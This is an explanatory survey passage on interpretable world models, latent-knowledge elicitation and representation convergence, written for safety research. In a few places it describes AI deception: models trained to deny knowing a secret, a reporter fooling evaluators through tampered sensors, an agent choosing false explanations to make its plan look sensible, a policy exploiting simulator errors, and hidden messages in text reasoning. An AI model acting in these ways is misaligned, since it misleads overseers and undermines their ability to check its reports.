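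In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. In one test, a researcher takes a captioned picture and finds the ten pictures that a vision network represents as most similar to it, and the ten captions that a language network represents as most similar to its caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the overlap is 0.3. Language networks that perform better tend to have a higher overlap with vision networks, although neither kind was trained on the other's kind of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

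Part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some scores rise with a network's size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks produce more accidental similarity, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times to find the score that chance alone would rarely exceed, then rescaled the results so that this score became zero. For example, if that score is 0.2, a raw score of 0.3 becomes (0.3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.125.

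Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and a global similarity score, which compares the whole arrangement of the inputs, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, but not in how far apart they place them.

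This correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that much of the drop can come from correcting the best score across all pairs of layers. When they compared networks at a fixed depth, the global score's trend with model size didn't change direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. It reports that language models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612) on the same kind of global score. Similar architecture can apparently produce similarity without any learning, though Gröger and colleagues' results give reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

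Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for planning agents in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained predictors of the same five environments on top of different image encoders, and compared each with a reference model that planned well. As training went on, the predictors built on two other kinds of transformer encoder became more like the reference in most environments, but the one built on ResNet, an older convolutional network, did not. It also planned much worse in some tasks, succeeding at pushing a block 26% of the time, compared with 68% to 90% for the others. Its architecture may have prevented convergence, or the predictor may not have been capable enough for the hypothesis to apply.

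None of these results shows that a predictor's concepts match people's in the cases that matter for the vault. Captions describe pictures in terms that people already use, so the neighbour test measures agreement about ordinary scenes. Two networks could represent a diamond's appearance in the same way but a tampered camera in different ways. Two world models could also share a concept that people lack. Convergence would then let one translation work for many models, but people would still have to find that translation.

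### Experiments on language models

Early experiments tested whether a network's activations contain the truth when its output doesn't. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues published measurement-tampering benchmarks, in which a model has to tell whether several sensors indicate success because the task succeeded or because something interfered with them. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in a prompt, then looked for the correct answer in the models' activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises other research from this period, which found that activations could help predict whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading.

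In later experiments, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*) trained three families of models to use a fact but deny knowing it. Models in one family, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then tested which techniques best helped another language model guess the secret. In every setting, the most effective techniques used only the model's text, not its activations. However, the researchers had trained the secrets into the models themselves and could state each one in a few words, so the experiments don't test whether anyone could recover a fact that people have no words for.

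Harris and colleagues tried to change what the model learns from flawed feedback. They labelled each training example with a description of the evaluator, then asked the trained model to answer for a better evaluator than any it had seen. In the vault example, this would mean telling the reporter during training how easily its audience can be fooled, then asking it to answer for an audience that can't be fooled.

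In one of their two tests, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model received its value in the label. At the end of training, the researchers set the label to 0. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. Results varied widely across the nine training runs, with the method working in six and failing in three.

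The test was also easier than the vault problem. Whenever s was below 1, calling a wrong answer incorrect earned more reward than accepting it, so the training data already included evaluators who rewarded honesty. The model only had to extend this pattern from s = 0.5 to s = 0. If a theft in the vault fools everyone, no evaluator in the training data would reward the honest answer, and the reporter would have to infer from other thefts which answer a better-informed evaluator would reward.

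## World models built to be read by people

A reporter like the one Christiano and colleagues describe has to translate whatever concepts the predictor has learned. Developers could avoid this translation by choosing the concepts before training, so that every number in the latent state has a name. They could also keep an opaque model and either explain only the part that confuses a particular person or try to decode the whole model.

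### Naming the concepts before training

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM), which is built from named concepts such as "lava" and "wall". Its encoder is a neural network that takes a picture of a game on a small grid and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for every concept in every cell. Its predictor calculates the next state from the current state and the action. The researchers wrote the predictor's rules themselves, so only the encoder learns.

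They wrote the rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). F means "at some step", G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". For example, this rule covers an agent that moves one cell to the right:

agent(2) ∧ right ∧ ¬wall(3) → X agent(3)

In ordinary logic every statement is either true or false, so small adjustments to the encoder would usually not change whether a rule holds. CGWM therefore uses fuzzy logic, in which "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is a × b, and "a or b" is a + b − ab. If "agent in cell 2" has a value of 0.9, "right" 0.8 and "wall in cell 3" 0.1, the rule gives "agent in cell 3" a value of 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.65, at the next step. A small change to any of the three inputs changes the result slightly, which a neural network needs in order to learn.

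The encoder learns to recognize lava without labels showing which cells contain it. In the harder of the two environments, each recorded game is labeled only with whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether the door opened. If a game ended on lava after the agent moved right from cell 2, one of the rules implies that cell 3 contains lava, so training raises the encoder's value for lava in cells that look like cell 3. Another rule causes training to lower that value for cells that the agent crossed safely.

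The encoder can also satisfy a rule in the wrong way. Under one rule, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. The encoder can satisfy this rule by recognising the wall, or by giving "agent" a value of 0 in every cell. To prevent the second, the researchers let such rules adjust only the concept in the "then" part. They also discourage the encoder from becoming certain too early in training.

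Both measures were necessary. With them, the encoder's average F1 score across all concepts was 1.00 in the harder environment. It fell to 0.25 without the restriction on rules and to 0.63 without the early uncertainty. The variables in those failed models still had names like "agent" and "door" but did not reliably track those objects. A reader who trusted the names would have been worse off than if the variables had no labels.

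### Planning with written rules

To plan, CGWM encodes the first picture and then uses only its rules to predict later states, each of which an engineer can read. A candidate plan gives every action a degree of truth at every step. The program starts with 128 random plans and adjusts each one 300 times to raise the value of "the agent eventually reaches the goal". It then carries out the best plan, taking the action with the highest value at each step. In the example above, raising "right" from 0.8 to 1 would raise "agent in cell 3" from 0.65 to 0.81.

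The researchers tested CGWM on two puzzles. In Ice Slider, the agent slides across the ice until it hits a rock or the edge. In Two Rooms, it has to press a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal in the other room. They compared CGWM with a version of LeWM, which learns its own latent state and dynamics. LeWM received a reward signal at every step of training and a new picture after every five actions. The table shows the share of puzzles each model solved.

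| Puzzle | CGWM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms, with a button and door but no lava | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms, with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, no more moves than the shortest solution | 100% | 3.6% |

In the simplest version of Two Rooms, which has no button, door or lava, both models solved nearly every puzzle. CGWM solved 96.3% of the puzzles in the full version with lava, and 88.4% when the researchers tripled the lava without retraining the model. LeWM rarely reached the goal with the extra lava.

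LeWM recognised the scene but made errors when predicting ahead. A linear probe recovered every concept from its encoding of a real picture. After 40 imagined steps, the probe's F1 score for the agent and the door was 0.86 when LeWM had trained on 3,200 games and 0.57 when it had trained on 50. CGWM's corresponding scores were 1.00 and 0.98, because its rules are exact and add no errors of their own.

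The researchers had to specify a lot by hand. For the full version of Two Rooms, they supplied six concepts, the three questions, 16 constraints and three transition rules, counting a rule once even if it applies to every cell and direction. The transition rules define exactly what every action does, so a conventional search could also solve the puzzles, and the researchers used one to find the shortest solutions to Ice Slider. Nothing in either game is random or hidden, and the encoder can identify each concept from a single tile of 8 by 8 pixels.

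The door that keeps opening and closing tests editing more than prediction. The researchers gave CGWM new rules for the door but LeWM no information about the change, so LeWM could not have predicted it. The result shows that a person can update a readable model by rewriting a few lines, but only if they know how the world has changed.

Andreoni and colleagues suggest combining written rules with learned components where knowledge is incomplete. They warn that if the rules are weaker, there may be more ways for the encoder to satisfy them with the wrong concepts. A mixed model would also have some unnamed latent variables, which people would again have to probe.

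### Correcting one person's model

An engineer who is puzzled by a robot's plan may need only one missing fact. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, treat explanation as model reconciliation. The robot has a model of its own abilities and surroundings, and the person watching has a different idea of that model. A plan that is best in the robot's model can therefore look wasteful or impossible to the person. An explanation is a set of corrections, E, that brings the person's model closer to the robot's and satisfies

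cost of the robot's plan in (person's model + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (person's model + E).

The usual aim is to find the smallest such set.

The example is a robot called Fetch, which can topple over if it drives with its arm extended and its torso raised. Tucking in its arm also lowers its torso. To deliver a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. The person doesn't know why Fetch tucks in its arm. The table shows how each further fact would change the person's view.

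| Fact the person learns | Shortest plan in the person's model | How the robot's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| The arm must be tucked before moving | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |
| The torso must be lowered before moving | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | Impossible |
| Tucking the arm lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Best |

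The shortest explanation is the first fact alone, but it stops working if the person later learns that the torso must also be lowered. An explanation using the last two facts is longer, but it still works after the person learns the first, because the robot's plan remains as good as any other.

A program finds the smallest explanation by starting with the person's model, adding corrections and working out the best plan after each change, until the robot's plan is among the best. This can take a long time, because 20 differences between the models can be combined in more than a million ways. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a faster method that replaces the full check with simpler ones, but its explanations can be incomplete.

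In one user study by Sreedharan and colleagues, people judged whether a simulated robot's routes through a building were valid and as short as possible. They could ask for explanations, which revealed details missing from their maps, and had a financial or similar incentive to answer correctly. Most judged the routes correctly and found the explanations useful. In another study, people had to explain a route to someone with a different map. When asked to reveal as little as possible, most gave the smallest explanation that would work. The researchers report these results only as majorities, so it isn't clear how much the explanations improved anyone's judgement.

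The method makes the person agree with the robot, even when the robot is wrong. The corridor robot from the introduction would explain its trip to the right by telling the engineer that the door is open. An engineer who had just seen the door shut would learn which entry in the model to fix, but one who hadn't would wrongly believe it was open. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe how an agent could use the same techniques to lie by choosing false statements that make its plan look sensible.

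Even a person who knows the agent's model may not understand its decisions. A chess player knows the same rules as a chess program but may still not see why a move is best. For such cases, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting people ask about a specific alternative and showing them how it would turn out. The method also requires the agent's model and the person's model to be written as lists of facts in shared terms. If the two use different concepts (an ontology mismatch), someone must first build at least a local approximation of the agent's model in the person's words.

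### Showing the situation the agent expected

A picture can avoid some of this translation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate a picture of how the world would have had to look for an agent to do what its user wanted. Suppose a warehouse robot drives past a pallet because it has learned to pick up only pallets of another colour. Its ordinary world model can show what would have happened if it had picked up the pallet, but not why it didn't. The picture would show the same scene with a pallet in the other colour, and the user could then change the pallet without retraining the robot.

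To generate such pictures, Singh and colleagues add a reverse world model to DreamerV3. DreamerV3's own model predicts forwards, and the reverse model estimates the earlier state from the later one and the action between them:

P(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

The user names the action they expected. The forward model predicts the result of that action, and the reverse model infers a state that would usually come before that result. Both models learn from the same recordings, with the order reversed for the reverse model.

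Seventy people watched videos of agents failing to make coffee in a simple game with invented recipes. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the environment, and participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. Guessing both at random would succeed about 6% of the time. All the participants saw four snapshots from the video, and 37 also saw the agent's prediction for each of those moments.

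| Change | Correct with expected states | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moving an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructing an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removing an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The explanations took no extra time, and people who saw them reported less mental effort. They also reported more trust, although the agents failed just as often in both groups.

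These differences are large for such a small study, but these agents were probably easier to explain than most. Singh and colleagues needed agents that would fail in a simple game, so they trained each one in a single layout that never changed. The state each agent expected was probably close to a picture of the original kitchen, and participants may have just spotted the difference between the two pictures. A third group given an ordinary picture of the original kitchen would have shown whether the reverse model added anything. In an environment that varied during training, many earlier states could lead to the same result, and the imagined state might differ from the real scene in ways unrelated to the agent's choice. An engineer could check for this by giving the imagined state to the policy and seeing whether it chose the expected action.

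The study also tested only whether people could find the cause of a failure. Singh and colleagues hope that users will then control agents by changing the agents' surroundings, but they did not test this.

### Decoding the whole model

Explaining one difference helps only someone who has noticed something odd, and a perfect fake picture in front of the vault's camera would give nobody a reason to ask for an explanation. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis proposes the much more ambitious goal of learning to read and edit the entire world model of an advanced AI system. Ruthenis argues that this would be enough to align the system (make it pursue what people want), even if its goals and plans stayed unreadable.

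The argument starts from the fact that people care about things that sensors measure only indirectly. The vault's owner wants the diamond to be safe, but developers can train the system only on what the camera shows. If they could find the variable for the diamond itself, they could train on that instead. Ruthenis suggests several ways to use such access:

- retrain the existing system to aim at the right variable
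- discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on it
- write a search program by hand that plans with the extracted model
- use the model only as a source of knowledge, with no policy attached

The variable could represent something narrower than human values as a whole, such as a willingness to accept correction or what a person means by an instruction.

The proposal depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis and on the world model being a single part of the system with a consistent format. Ruthenis argues that an advanced planner can't determine in advance which facts it will need, so it needs access to all of them. For example, a system that plays chess against someone while arguing with them should use what it learns from the argument to predict their moves. If every concept has the same format, researchers could work out that format once instead of decoding concepts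 one by one.

Ruthenis acknowledges that current systems don't clearly fit this description. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis thinks either researchers haven't found the unified model yet or it appears only in more capable systems. In Anthropic's experiment with a Spanish passage, Claude called the passage French while continuing it in Spanish, which is also hard to reconcile with a single store of facts.

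Several readers objected in the comments. One argued that an AI could hold many rough versions of a human concept and that its training would determine which ones it learned, so people would have to influence the training as well as read the result. Ruthenis conceded that "human values" might be this muddled, but expected the other targets to be more definite. Another reader was confident that researchers could find concepts such as chairs, but not abstract ones such as values. When someone else mentioned the view that human values are complex and fragile, Ruthenis replied that an advanced system would have to learn many complicated concepts anyway. Another reader pointed out that even if the hypothesis is true, people could read only concepts that have a natural form, that the AI has learned faithfully, and that people can understand.

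Another objection was that two agents with the same concepts can have very different goals. Ruthenis agreed, but said the plan is to use the concepts to build a new agent with the right goal, not to assume that the old one has it. This answers the objection, but the new agent could still exploit errors in the model. Training a policy on the variable for the diamond would favor actions after which the model predicts that the diamond is safe, including actions for which the prediction is wrong. Reading the model can help people find such errors, but does not remove them. Kieto's policy exploited its simulator's errors even though the simulator had a label for every quantity.

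### What readability costs

A commenter on Ruthenis's post argues that readable models would be less capable, using the example of a language model that plans with a world model written in text. The text would tend to drift towards wording that people can't follow, and might contain hidden messages. If people forced it to stay readable, it could grow to terabytes, and every step of reasoning would need a full run of the language model. The commenter gives no measurements, and the argument concerns size and speed more than accuracy.

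The taxi network illustrates how much larger a readable model might have to be. It fits more than 4,500 intersections into 1,600 numbers. A version with a separate, labelled number for each intersection would need almost three times as many numbers, or would have to leave out most of the map to stay the same size. Other readable formats could be more compact, since two map coordinates are enough to identify an intersection.

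A fixed list of concepts can also make predictions less accurate if it omits something relevant, as the coarse categories in the Tempe crash did. Uber's later software apparently predicted the crossing while still using readable labels such as "pedestrian", so the fault was in the particular categories and goals used before the crash rather than in making them readable.

In some comparisons, making a model more readable did not hurt performance or even improved it. The decoder that Guei and colleagues added to MuZero had no consistent effect on its playing strength. In the SIMMER kitchen, GPT-5.4 planned much better when prompted to predict each action's effects and check for hazards. That prompt also gave it more text to reason with, so the improvement may not have come from readability itself.

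Andreoni and colleagues' version of LeWM has a separate list of numbers for each cell of the grid, whereas the original has one list for the whole scene. After ten imagined steps in Two Rooms, the F1 score for the agent and the door was 0.90 with the separate lists and 0.00 with the single one. Arranging the latent state like the grid seems to have made it both easier to read and more accurate, even though nobody had named its variables. Part of the difference may come from the probe, which had to read the single list through an extra decoder.

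CGWM's much larger advantage over LeWM doesn't show whether readability helps, because CGWM also received the complete rules of the game. NeSy-MM, an earlier model that the researchers adapted for comparison, received the same rules and labels but recognised the concepts less well, with an average F1 score of 0.78 in Two Rooms. That comparison shows that CGWM's training method is better, but it can't show whether named concepts make a model perform worse, because both models use them.

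A fair test would train two models on the same recordings, one with named variables and one with unrestricted variables, and have each learn its own dynamics. The environment would also need to contain something that the named variables leave out. In Two Rooms, six concepts describe everything that can affect the agent, so a model restricted to them loses no relevant information.
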